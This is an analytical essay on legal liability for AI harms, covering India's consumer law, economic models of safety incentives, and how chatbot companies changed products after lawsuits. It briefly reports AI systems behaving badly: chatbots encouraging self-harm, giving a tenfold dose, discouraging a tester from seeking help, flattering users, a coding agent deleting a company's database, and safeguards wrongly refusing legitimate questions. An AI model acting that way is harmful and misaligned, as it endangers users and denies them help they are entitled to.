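According to ThePrint's *Who is liable if AI causes you harm?* (2026), the Indian government said in its AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 that India did not yet need a separate AI law, because existing statutes such as the Consumer Protection Act could govern AI applications. Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) examined whether that Act was adequate for this purpose in *AI and Consumer Rights in India*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras.

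They first matched examples of AI harm to the Act. A chatbot that encouraged self-harm could cause injury, illness or death, and one that gave a customer false information about refunds would be a deficient service. A coding agent that wiped a database, or a self-driving car that overrode its user, could involve a deficiency, an injury or property damage.

They then matched companies to the three kinds of defendant. Data providers and model developers could be manufacturers. A company that fine-tuned a model could be a seller, and also a service provider if it offered the service itself. A company that only used a fine-tuned model would be a service provider. The authors concluded that the Act "seems adequate" for consumer-facing AI because its definitions were wide enough to cover all these harms and companies.

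This is a little generous in places. A company like PocketOS, whose database an AI agent deleted, would not normally be a consumer. A company that fine-tunes a model and sells it under its own name also fits the definition of a manufacturer, which exposes it to stricter liability than a seller faces. Kumar and colleagues mention only briefly that the Act may exclude free AI applications, although this exclusion could affect more users than any other gap they identify.

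Their main concerns are causation and shared responsibility. They ask how anyone could establish that a chatbot's responses motivated a person to harm himself. They also suggest that the authorities may have to examine a model's design as well as its effects, because false answers result from the design. To illustrate shared responsibility, they describe a hospital whose AI tool mistakes a patient's cancer for something benign. The hospital, the device's manufacturer, the algorithm's developer and the supplier of unrepresentative training images might all have contributed. The Act is written for companies with distinct roles and has no formula for dividing compensation. To address this, they suggest learning from the American approach in *Vandermark*, which makes every company in the chain of distribution liable.

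Menon and colleagues want legislators to go further and expressly include software and AI systems in the definition of a product. They also propose making each company's liability depend on how much control it had, borrowing the EU's rules on disclosure and presumptions, and setting up specialist AI benches within existing courts.

They fear that victims will be unable to identify anyone responsible, and that courts will simply blame the most visible company. Indian case law supports the second fear more than the first. In *Savita Garg v. National Heart Institute* (2004), the Supreme Court let a widow sue a hospital without naming the doctors who had treated her husband, and required the hospital to show that it had taken proper care. India's securities regulator has gone further by making the exchanges and intermediaries it supervises solely responsible for the outputs of the AI tools they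 use.

Menon and colleagues object that such rules punish deployers for faults they did not cause. That may be true, but unlike a patient, a deployer can choose its supplier and negotiate an indemnity.

Their case for new evidence rules is more persuasive, though they overstate the problem when they say that claimants cannot compel technical disclosure. Section 38 gives consumer commissions a civil court's power to order a party to produce documents. But the Act does not require AI companies to keep detailed records, and it has no equivalent of the EU's presumptions for technically complex cases.

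Parliament has considered smaller changes. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Consumer Protection Act to address unfair practices in digital marketplaces* describes a bill, introduced in December 2025, that would expand the definition of an unfair trade practice to cover undisclosed fees and personalised pricing, and would also address some uses of algorithms. These changes would help overcharged shoppers more than people injured by a chatbot.

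### Commissions, the regulator and the courts

India has 677 district consumer commissions, 35 state commissions and one national commission, according to slides published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. A claimant can file online in the district where she lives. Because the price she paid determines which commission hears the case, a claim over a cheap subscription starts in a district commission even if somebody died. In *Rutu Mihir Panchal v. Union of India* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld this rule against a challenge by a widow seeking more than ₹500 million over a fatal car fire.

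A consumer commission can award compensation and punitive damages, and can order a company to stop offering a hazardous service. It should try to decide a complaint within three months, or five if the goods need testing. For a test, it normally seals a sample and sends it to a laboratory, which it could not do with a hosted chatbot. It could instead rely on evidence such as the chat log and experts' written statements.

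The commissions may not meet these deadlines. India Justice Report's *Consumer Justice Report 2026* (2026) assessed their budgets, staff and workload. Moneylife's *High-profile Orders and AI Hype Cannot Hide a Broken Consumer Justice System* cites that study to argue that the consumer justice system does not work.

The Central Consumer Protection Authority is a regulator that acts for consumers as a class. It can investigate on its own initiative, seize documents and file complaints with the commissions. It can also order a company to recall dangerous goods or withdraw a dangerous service, and to refund the price. For misleading advertisements, it can fine a manufacturer up to ₹1 million, or ₹5 million for each later offence. The Act does not list compensation for injuries among the orders it can make. But if paying subscribers and free users had the same model, an order to withdraw it could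 protect both.

In November 2026 the Delhi High Court held that the Consumer Protection Authority must give reasons before treating a complaint as an individual grievance, according to LiveLaw's *Consumer Protection Authority Must Give Reasons Before Treating Complaint As 'Individual Grievance'* (2026). The court recognised that one consumer's complaint can raise issues that affect many others. A parent with a single alarming chat log could use this ruling to press for an investigation of the whole model.

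The Act does not displace other laws, so an injured person can also sue for negligence in an ordinary civil court. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) predicts that general negligence principles will apply alongside the Act when AI systems produce unsafe outputs. The claimant does not need to have paid for the chatbot, but she must prove carelessness. Civil suits in India can take many years.

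As of August 2026, Kumar and colleagues had seen no AI-related consumer case in the Indian courts, and none appears to have emerged by early December. They suggest this is because enforcement agencies lack technical capacity and consumers lack awareness. The law's exclusion of free services could be another reason.

Indian courts hear other disputes about AI. Chambers describes a successful claim by the singer Arijit Singh over clones of his voice, and a copyright suit against OpenAI by the news agency ANI. In another case, the online marketplace IndiaMart asked the Calcutta High Court to make ChatGPT display links to its website. According to JSA's *ChatGPT is not an Intermediary says Calcutta High Court* (2026), the court refused to order this while the case was pending because IndiaMart had not shown even an apparent right to appear on a private AI platform. IndiaMart was not suing as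 an injured consumer, but the court's view that ChatGPT is not an intermediary could help someone who is, because OpenAI could not then use the safe harbour in section 79.

### The same overdose, free and paid

Suppose the father who asked a chatbot about paracetamol lives in Pune, and the model again introduced the tenfold error that caused his daughter's liver failure. The table compares his position if the chatbot was free with his position if he paid ₹399 a month for it.

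| Question | Free chatbot | Paid subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Is the daughter a consumer? | Probably not, unless a commission extends *V.P. Shantha* to chatbots | Yes, if she counts as a beneficiary of the service her father bought |
| Does it matter whether the chatbot is a product? | No, because nobody bought it | Yes, because he could then rely on strict liability |
| What must he prove about the company? | That it was careless | That the chatbot was defective or, if it is only a service, that the service was deficient and probably that the company was negligent |
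| Where would he claim? | In a civil court | In the district commission in Pune |

The father who paid should argue that the chatbot is a product and, in case that fails, that the service was deficient. Much would depend on how the company had described the chatbot. If it had advertised reliable answers about health, an answer recommending a tenfold overdose would fall well short of that claim. If it had consistently told users not to rely on the chatbot for doses, he would have more trouble identifying a standard that the company had failed to meet, though he could still argue that the contract implied a reasonable level of safety. As in Germany, causation should be relatively easy to prove.

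The father who used the free chatbot could ask the Authority to investigate, but he would probably need to sue in negligence to get compensation. He would have to show, for instance, that the company had failed to test the model on common children's medicines. Parliament could remove most of the difference between the two cases by extending the definition of "service" to cover free services that a business provides for commercial reasons.

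## How strongly does each legal regime reward spending on safety?

Liability law compensates people after an injury, but a company that expects to pay also has a reason to prevent injuries. That reason is stronger when victims get paid more often and receive more. The United States, the EU and India differ on both.

### Care and scale

Much of the economic theory of accidents comes from Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School. In the model that Shavell (2005) sets out in *Liability for Accidents*, a company spends $x$ on care, and the probability of an accident, $p(x)$, falls as it spends more. If an accident does harm $h$, the expected cost to society is

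$$x + p(x)h$$

and the best level of care makes this total as small as possible.

Under strict liability, a developer pays for its precautions and for all the harm, so its costs match society's and it chooses the best level of care. Under negligence, it pays for harm only if it took less care than the court requires. If the court sets its standard at the best level, the developer will meet it, because falling short and paying damages would cost more. In theory, then, both rules lead to the same level of care. In practice, strict liability rewards more kinds of care, because a court applying negligence can only require precautions that it can observe and evaluate. The court can check whether a developer installed a filter, but not easily whether the developer chose its training examples well.

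The rules differ more in their effect on how widely a company releases a risky product. The invented chatbot holds 100 million health conversations a year. With the safeguard, which costs 20 cents per conversation, five serious injuries still occur each year. At $10 million each, they add 50 cents per conversation. A strictly liable developer must cover the full 70 cents, but a developer liable only for negligence covers just the 20 cents for the safeguard, because it has taken due care. The second developer will therefore offer conversations worth only 40 cents to the user, even though each costs society 70 cents.

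That argument leaves out benefits to other people. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that many uses of AI help people who never pay the developer. If the 40-cent conversation also brings 40 cents of benefit to others, it should go ahead, but strict liability might prevent it. To address this, Shavell proposes combining strict liability with subsidies. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would work, because the government would have to subsidise particular kinds of answers, not AI in general.

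If a court decided that the chatbot with the safeguard was not defective, even strict product liability would not make the developer pay for the five remaining injuries.

Shavell also distinguishes customers from strangers. Customers who know how dangerous a product is will pay less for a more dangerous one, so the market rewards safety even without liability. If they underestimate the danger, they buy too much of the product, and strict liability corrects this by adding the cost of injuries to the price. Strangers can't reward safety this way because they aren't buying the product. Suzanne Adams, for example, never used the chatbot that allegedly fed her son's delusions, so she could not have protected herself by switching to a safer one.

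### When is the safeguard worth buying?

The safeguard costs $35 million a year, including $15 million for the useful answers it blocks, and prevents five of the ten injuries. Assume the developer bears the whole cost because users pay less for a chatbot that refuses good questions. Let $q$ be the chance that an injury leads to full payment.

If the developer is liable for all injuries, it expects to pay $100q$ million without the safeguard. With it, the developer expects to pay $50q$ million in damages plus $35 million for the safeguard. Buying it saves money when

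$$100q > 50q + 35, \quad \text{so } q > 0.7$$

Now suppose that a court treats the design without the safeguard as defective and makes the developer pay for all ten injuries, but treats the design with it as safe and awards nothing. The condition becomes

$$100q > 35, \quad \text{so } q > 0.35$$

The safeguard is now worth buying at half the previous chance of payment, because it also frees the developer from paying for the five injuries it does not prevent. But if victims can recover only for injuries that the safeguard would have prevented, the developer without it expects to pay for five, and

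$$50q > 35, \quad \text{so } q > 0.7$$

This last rule is closest to American and European law, which require a claimant to prove that the defect caused her injury. But it can be very hard to tell which five injuries the safeguard would have prevented. Ramakrishnan points out that American judges sometimes relax the requirement to prove causation. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court let the trial court infer causation where the defendant's negligence had made that type of accident more likely. If courts inferred causation for all ten victims, the threshold would move back towards 0.35.

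A threshold of 0.7 is high. Suppose a victim has to recognise the cause and sue, overcome legal defences, and prove the case. With an 80% chance of success at each of these three stages, $q$ is only about 0.51. Each chance would have to be about 89% for $q$ to reach 0.7.

The size of the award matters as much as the chance of getting it. If victims receive $D$ million each instead of $10 million, the 0.7 threshold becomes

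$$q > \frac{35}{5D} = \frac{7}{D}$$

At $20 million per injury, the threshold falls to 0.35. At $7 million or less, the safeguard doesn't save the developer money even if every victim is compensated. The developer's legal fees and any damage to its reputation would make the safeguard more attractive.

### The three regimes compared

The table lists what raises or lowers $q$, or the sum paid, for a serious injury.

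| Factor | United States | European Union | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Lowers $q$, since courts may treat a chatbot as a service or its answers as information | Raises $q$ for claims about software, less clearly for claims about a wrong answer | Lowers $q$ sharply for free users and bystanders |
| Burden of proof | Mixed, since claimants have an easier task in California than in Texas | Raises $q$ through presumptions in technically complex cases | Lowers $q$, with no such presumptions |
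| Access to evidence | Raises $q$ through extensive disclosure before trial | Raises $q$, though the new disclosure orders are untested | Lowers $q$ where companies keep poor records |
| Size of damages | Raises the sum through jury awards and punitive damages | Lowers the sum, with modest awards for pain and little use of punitive damages | Usually lowers the sum, though commissions can award punitive damages |
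| Class procedures | Mixed, since judges coordinate injury suits but rarely approve them as class actions | Could raise $q$, since approved organisations can sue for groups of consumers | Could raise $q$ through joint complaints and the consumer regulator |
| Immunity | Lowers $q$ through free-speech defences and, less often, Section 230 | Little effect on text the model wrote | Probably little effect on text the model wrote |
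| Cost of suing | Raises $q$ for large claims, which lawyers take for a share of the award | Lowers $q$ where a losing claimant must pay the company's costs | Mixed, since filing is cheap but cases can be slow |

The EU probably gives a seriously injured user the best chance of winning, and the United States probably offers the largest awards. The regime where victims win most often could therefore easily differ from the one that most rewards spending on safety. Suppose that American victims have a 40% chance of receiving $20 million and European victims a 70% chance of receiving $3 million. Preventing five injuries would then save the developer, on average, $40 million in the United States but only $10.5 million in Europe. A safeguard that prevented those injuries and cost between those two amounts would be worth buying only under the American regime.

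Those figures are invented, and nobody has measured $q$ for chatbots in any of the three places. If American courts accepted free-speech defences in most cases and $q$ fell to 10%, the American saving would be $10 million, slightly less than the European one. Smaller injuries might also reverse the ranking, because few American lawyers would take a difficult case against OpenAI for a share of $50,000. In the EU, $q$ could fall close to zero for claims about answers under the Directive if the Court of Justice decides that a wrong dose is only information.

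India probably gives developers the weakest incentive to spend on safety for now. Its consumer law mostly excludes bystanders, even though Shavell's theory suggests that liability is most needed for harm to them. The consumer regulator can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous service, which could cost the developer far more than any single damages award, but the regulator would have to be willing to do this to a popular chatbot.

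A developer that trains one model for the whole world can add up a safeguard's savings across all three regimes, so it does not have to justify the safeguard in each country separately. European users might then benefit from a precaution that the developer took because of American juries. This applies less to filters, which the developer can switch on in one country and leave off in another.

Incentives also depend on who in the supply chain pays for accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a developer that licenses an AI model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancellations. The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, while the developer may spend too little because it recovers only part of the benefit through its fees. In the basic model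 only the agencies bear the cost of accidents, but Tsoy finds similar results when the developer is liable. This suggests that the choice between targeting developers and deployers matters less than one might expect, provided they can bargain over fees. The analysis covers routine errors, not catastrophes.

### Small losses, wrong refusals and missing tests

Some harms are too small for anyone to sue over. Shavell gives the example of a $100 loss that is certain to occur without precautions and would cost the victim $200 to pursue in court. Nobody sues, so the company takes no precautions. If victims did sue, the company would spend $1 on a precaution that cut the risk to 1%, and the expected cost to society, including the occasional suit, would fall from $100 to $4. A chatbot that costs a million people $100 each by misstating refund rules presents the same problem. Group claims help, but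 only if people realise they were misled.

Liability can also make a chatbot too cautious. In the version of the example where the safeguard prevents five injuries but its wrong refusals cause two others, it costs society $55 million and prevents only $50 million of harm. A developer that pays for harmful answers but not for refusals ignores the two extra injuries. With $q$ at 0.9, the safeguard saves it $45 million in damages for $35 million, so the developer adopts it despite the net loss to society.

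Ramakrishnan raises the concern that if developers had to pay damages whenever someone used an answer about safe doses of common medicines for self-harm, their models might refuse such questions far too often. Negligence law and a risk-utility test both allow a developer to argue that answering was justified. That argument may be hard to win in front of a jury, because jurors meet the injured user but not the people a refusal would have harmed.

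More worryingly, tests can become evidence against the developer. Suppose a developer is liable for all injuries, but $q$ is 0.3 because victims can rarely prove that the chatbot was to blame. Without testing, it expects to pay $30 million. Internal tests would reveal the danger, but they would also help claimants and raise $q$ to 0.6. The developer would then expect to pay $60 million without the safeguard or $65 million with it. Its cheapest option is not to test, even though the safeguard would be worthwhile for society.

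Stricter liability does not remove a company's incentive to stay ignorant of its product's risks. Ramakrishnan notes that a strictly liable company still has reason to avoid producing evidence of causation, and that proof of what it knew can bring punitive damages. Under negligence, failing to test can itself count as careless, which gives companies a reason to test. The EU's development-risk defence also gives a developer less reason to stay ignorant, since it cannot rely on its own staff's ignorance.

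### Harm larger than the company

A company cannot lose more than it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it many times over. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. The table gives the expected costs, in millions of dollars, of the three safety programmes the developer can choose between. The insured company has $20 billion of cover, priced at exactly the insurer's expected payout.

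| Programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Uninsured company's expected total | Insured company's expected total | Society's expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 500 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 260 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 175 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 225 | 400 |

The comprehensive programme is by far the best for society, but a strictly liable company without insurance would choose the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here because a careful company has a chance of escaping liability. That is partly true. If taking the advanced precautions guaranteed that it would not be liable, the company would spend $50 million on them to avoid an expected total of $60 million. But no liability rule could make the comprehensive programme worthwhile for an uninsured company, because it expects to lose only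 $100 million by doing nothing.

Insurance increases what the company has at stake. In the table, it leads the company to choose the advanced programme, but only because the premium falls when the company takes more care. If the insurer charged every company the same premium, the company would have no more reason to be careful than before. Economists use the term moral hazard for the temptation to take more risk once someone else bears the loss. Insurers can reduce it by inspecting companies, setting conditions and making them pay part of each claim.

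*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that companies can buy at most about $20 billion of cover commercially. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, argues that insurance would improve safety most for rare catastrophes that hurt people other than customers, and that the fear of losing customers already encourages companies to prevent routine product accidents. The article recommends requiring the largest developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer that they own jointly. Comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), posted on the Institute for Law & AI's website but expressing only their authors' views, add that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a company that owes nothing has little to insure.

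Ramakrishnan warns that a company already facing a ruinous claim could gamble on a risky new model in the hope of earning enough to survive. Courts are unlikely to stop a disaster in advance, judging by lawyers' scepticism reported in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*.

### Is product liability worth its cost?

Shavell favours strict liability for many dangerous activities but is sceptical of it for products. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that market forces and regulation already encourage companies to make many products safe, and that insurance already compensates many victims. Meanwhile, more than a dollar goes to legal expenses for every dollar that victims receive through the legal system. They conclude that product liability is often not worthwhile for widely sold products.

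Chatbots are widely sold, but Polinsky and Shavell's argument against product liability for widely sold products fits them less well than it fits toasters. Polinsky and Shavell accept that liability may be desirable where market forces and regulation are weak. Users cannot easily tell how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice, and some may prefer a flattering chatbot to a safer one. The United States also has little regulation of what chatbots may tell adults about health.

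In their reply to the article, law professors Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) defend product liability mainly as a way for injured people to hold a wrongdoer to account. If they are right, weighing deterrence against legal fees leaves out much of the law's purpose. A family like the Raines, for example, might want a public finding about what OpenAI did even if insurance had covered every loss.

Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects to broad strict liability for a different reason. Many victims already have health insurance, so if developers insured against the same injuries and raised their prices to pay for it, customers would pay twice for overlapping cover. Stricter liability would benefit customers only if the improvement in safety were worth more than the cost of the extra insurance.

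### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, favours stricter liability. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he argues that courts ask too narrow a set of questions in negligence cases. When a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether he needed such a heavy car. Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI developer used standard safety techniques, but not whether it should have built the model at all. A Rhode Island bill that he helped design would make a developer liable if its model did something that would be a tort if a human did it, and neither the user nor a company that had modified the model intended or could have foreseen that conduct.

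Ramakrishnan takes a broader view of what negligence can cover. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. By analogy, releasing a dangerous model could be negligent even if the developer had no way to make it safer. Ramakrishnan also proposes that juries be allowed to infer carelessness when a model does something plainly unacceptable, such as encouraging suicide. That would make carelessness much easier for claimants to prove, without making developers pay for every injury.

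Weil's more original proposal concerns disasters too large for anyone to compensate. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of something much worse. Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million accident and, through the same flaw, a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $10 million. To make the developer bear that cost in advance, a court would have to charge it

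$$\frac{\$10\text{ million}}{0.01} = \$1\text{ billion}$$

in punitive damages if the smaller accident happened.

Weil acknowledges several difficulties. American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and have never based them on a disaster that did not happen. The proposal also does little if catastrophes come without warning. A developer might eliminate the small accidents while leaving the larger danger in place, so Weil wants the formula to depend heavily on how closely the two are linked. Someone would also have to estimate the one-in-a-million figure, and a tenfold error in that estimate would change the award tenfold.

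The punitive award in the example, at 100 times the compensation, also raises a constitutional problem. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than about nine times the compensation would be lawful. A statute might persuade the Court to allow more, but could not override the limit.

In another piece published by the Institute for Law & AI, Weil describes problems that liability cannot fix. For instance, a developer that pushes its rivals to move faster would not have to pay for the accidents they then cause.

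### Negligence and compliance as limits on liability

Some proposals would reduce liability for developers that meet a standard. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes one by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis, under which an AI system is reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all humans and AI systems doing the same task. Courts would not have to examine how the model works. But if the average were 12 injuries per 100 million conversations, a developer whose chatbot caused 10 would owe nothing and would have no reason to buy the safeguard.

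Some proposals would let developers defend themselves by showing that they had followed approved rules. In 2025, the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that private bodies certify AI developers, and that certified developers be protected from claims over their customers' misuse. Such a defence would give developers more certainty. It could also make them less inclined to avoid testing, if the rules required tests and protected companies that published bad results.

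The defence works well for precautions that the rules require. If they required the $35 million safeguard and gave complete immunity to developers that installed it, the threshold would be 0.35. But suppose that a second safeguard, costing $5 million, would prevent two of the remaining five injuries. A developer liable for all injuries would buy it whenever

$$20q > 5, \quad \text{so } q > 0.25$$

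whereas one with complete immunity would never buy it to save on damages. Rules written for last year's models would make this worse.

American courts usually treat compliance with safety regulations as evidence of care, not a complete defence. Medical devices are an exception, because in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court blocked most state-law claims over devices that the federal regulator had examined and approved individually. No regulator examines chatbots nearly as closely. Under the EU's directive, compliance is a defence only if complying with the law caused the defect.

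Ramakrishnan would use standards to increase liability instead. A developer that lost a case would pay extra damages if it had not looked for the danger, disclosed it or hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, its directors might also have to pay personally if it had not taken a precaution that a comparable company had. These penalties would make it more expensive to remain ignorant of a danger, but a company could still hope that nobody would trace the harm to its model. He therefore thinks developers also need rules that apply before anyone is hurt.

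Such rules need meaningful penalties. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) notes that S.B. 53, a California law requiring large AI companies to report risks and safeguards, caps financial penalties at $1 million. A developer would not buy a $35 million safeguard to avoid a fine of that size.

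## What has liability done to safety and innovation in practice?

Economists have tested some of these predictions in older industries, where decades of lawsuits provide plenty of data. Moderate liability seems to be correlated with more research, but a sudden and unpredictable increase in liability has driven suppliers out of at least one market. Chatbot companies have changed their products since the first suits against them, though it is hard to tell how much of the change the suits caused.

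### Research spending and implants

In 1990 the business scholar Michael Porter argued that American product liability was so extreme and uncertain that it held back innovation. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, tested that idea on manufacturers. At low and moderate liability costs, companies that faced higher costs did more research. At the sample average, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by 15%, for example from 2% to 2.3%. At very high liability costs, liability reduced research spending.

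The study compared large companies with each other in the 1980s, so it is hard to rule out that makers of novel, risky products simply spend more on both insurance and research. More research also doesn't necessarily make products safer, since an AI developer that doubled its research budget might spend all the extra money on making its model better at coding.

In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) studied a more sudden change. Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, used a polymer from the chemical company DuPont. The joints failed, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and many patients sued DuPont instead. A leading maker of silicone breast implants also went bankrupt, and patients sued its suppliers. Large chemical companies then began cutting off supplies to implant makers, including those whose implants had nothing wrong with them.

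Galasso and Luo compared American patents for medical implants, excluding jaw and breast implants, with those for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the rest. Patients' fear of implants probably doesn't explain the drop, because it should have hurt foreign implant makers too, and American companies' patenting fell even relative to theirs. Foreign companies could more easily buy polymers elsewhere. DuPont's own polymer research did not suffer.

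In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making an implant, and implant patenting recovered about four or five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the implants that were never developed cost society at least $4.1 billion a year. That figure does not subtract any injuries those implants would have caused.

They name AI as a field where the same thing could happen, because harms are hard to predict and many innovators are start-ups that could go bankrupt. Character.AI's bankruptcy fits this pattern, and Garcia's case against Google resembled the jaw patients' case against DuPont. A model developer that feared such suits could refuse to license its model to mental health start-ups.

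But implants were a small part of DuPont's business, while a model is often the main product an AI developer sells, so the developer would lose more by withdrawing. A start-up that lost its supplier could also build on an open-weight model, whereas implant makers had no free substitute.

### Did lawsuits make products safer?

The best large study of this question also concerns medical devices. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading manufacturers from 1995 to 2020, 16 of which faced mass litigation. While the suits lasted, about seven years on average, a sued company became about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device in the same category as the one in dispute. Competitors' applications in that category fell about half as much. The decline did not spread to other categories, and it ended around the second year after the suits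 did.

New devices introduced during and after the suits had fewer reports of death and injury, and such reports made up a smaller share of all reported problems. Companies also filed more safety-related patents during the suits, but the increase stopped when the suits ended. The evidence that the devices were safer is suggestive but not conclusive, because the economists did not know how many patients used each device. There could have been fewer injuries because fewer patients used the devices, or because doctors stopped using them on their sickest patients.

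Device makers may have delayed new products partly because they feared a redesign would be used as evidence against the old version. Chatbot companies have the same reason to wait, but they have mostly not waited. OpenAI would find it difficult to leave ChatGPT unchanged through seven years of litigation while its rivals released new models every few months.

Another finding from the device study probably applies more directly to AI. Between 1999 and 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration let some manufacturers report problems to a database that the public could not see, which received 5.8 million reports. Reports made lawsuits more likely only when they were public. Harm from chatbots is also mostly hidden, since conversations are private and a family may never see them. Liability can encourage developers to prevent only the harms that somebody eventually notices and traces to the chatbot.

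Research on small aircraft is less favourable to liability. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and that this cut sales of new planes by 90%. Pilots kept flying old planes, which raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% over the next two decades. Higher prices also led some people to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often. Liability may not explain the whole fall in sales, because the early 1980s also brought a recession and very high interest rates.

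Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, studied a 1994 law that exempted manufacturers from claims over small planes once they were 18 years old. The manufacturers could no longer change those planes, so any effect on safety had to come from owners and pilots. When the manufacturer's liability ended, the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's summary in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013). Owners and pilots apparently took more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer.

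That result applies to some users of AI but not others. A company that gives a coding agent access to its database can keep better backups, much as a pilot can maintain a plane. But a 14-year-old who is in love with a chatbot is unlikely to become more careful because his mother can no longer sue.

Hosted chatbots mostly avoid the problem of old planes, because the company can replace the model for everyone at once. The homebuilt planes are a more worrying precedent, because if lawsuits make the popular chatbots too restrictive, some users may move to companion apps that have fewer safeguards and are run by companies with nothing to lose in a lawsuit.

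### What AI companies changed after the suits

The table lists the main changes to chatbots, with the legal pressure on the company at the time and the other plausible causes.

| Date | Change | Legal pressure | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI restricts sexual conversations with minors | Garcia sued the same day | Work that had begun earlier |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announces further protections for teenagers | Two Texas families had sued days earlier | Press reports about dangerous characters |
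| August 2025 | Meta stops its chatbots from discussing self-harm or romance with teenagers | No comparable suit seems to have prompted it | A Reuters investigation and a senator's inquiry |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces crisis routing and parental controls | The Raines had sued in late August | Plans already under way |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | Suits by several families | Regulators' questions and a Senate bill |
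| January 2026 | Meta announces a pause in teenagers' access to its AI characters | A child-safety trial in New Mexico was about to begin | New parental controls in development |
| February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Several suits blamed the model | Newer models, and few remaining users |

eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* notes that Character.AI made its first change on the day Garcia filed suit. The timing doesn't by itself show that the suit caused the change, because engineers could hardly have designed the restrictions in a few hours. The company may have known that a suit or a newspaper article was coming, or it may have brought forward an announcement it had already planned.

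The December changes went further. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* describes a pop-up link to a suicide hotline, a reminder after an hour of chatting, and a plan to show parents how long their children spent on the site and with which characters.

Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, calls Character.AI's approach to safety deeply reactive. Shortly after Garcia sued, the reporter's team found many characters devoted to suicide on the site. One responded as if offended when a tester wanted to seek human help, and discouraged the tester from contacting a hotline. This supports the view that outsiders were finding dangers before the company dealt with them, though a handful of conversations cannot show how often the safeguards failed.

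Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators when it announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors in October 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Its statement did not give the lawsuits as a reason, but a company's lawyers would advise leaving them out in any case. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributes the ban to the suits and pressure from lawmakers. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had announced a bill to keep minors off AI companions the day before the ban was announced, and the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from the company in September. With so many pressures at once, nobody can say what the suits alone would have achieved.

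OpenAI left a clearer record. In early August 2025, before the Raines sued, it admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and introduced reminders to take breaks. On 26 August, the day they sued, it published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The company had planned to share more after its next major update, but wrote that "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it important to do so sooner.

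A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) promised parental controls within a month, announced that ChatGPT would pass sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, and said that this work was already under way. If that is true, the deaths and the publicity around them affected the timing of OpenAI's changes more than their content. The company has an interest in saying so, because it would rather not suggest that it needed a lawsuit to protect suicidal teenagers. Internal planning documents from before August would help settle the question, and the Raines' lawyers can ask for them.

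ChatGPT's parental controls let parents link their accounts to a teenager's, set quiet hours and turn off voice and image tools, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. Parents may also receive an alert about a high-risk chat, but cannot read the full transcript. In an early 2026 post that also discussed the coordination of the California suits, OpenAI described plans to notify someone when a user may need support.

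Litigation explains OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4o less well. The company first removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, nearly three weeks before the Raines sued. It restored GPT-4o for paying users within days because many people complained. When OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, it explained that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The suits may have made OpenAI more eager to withdraw GPT-4o, but the company already wanted to replace it. The episode also shows that customers don't always reward safety, since many demanded the return of a model that the plaintiffs describe as dangerously flattering.

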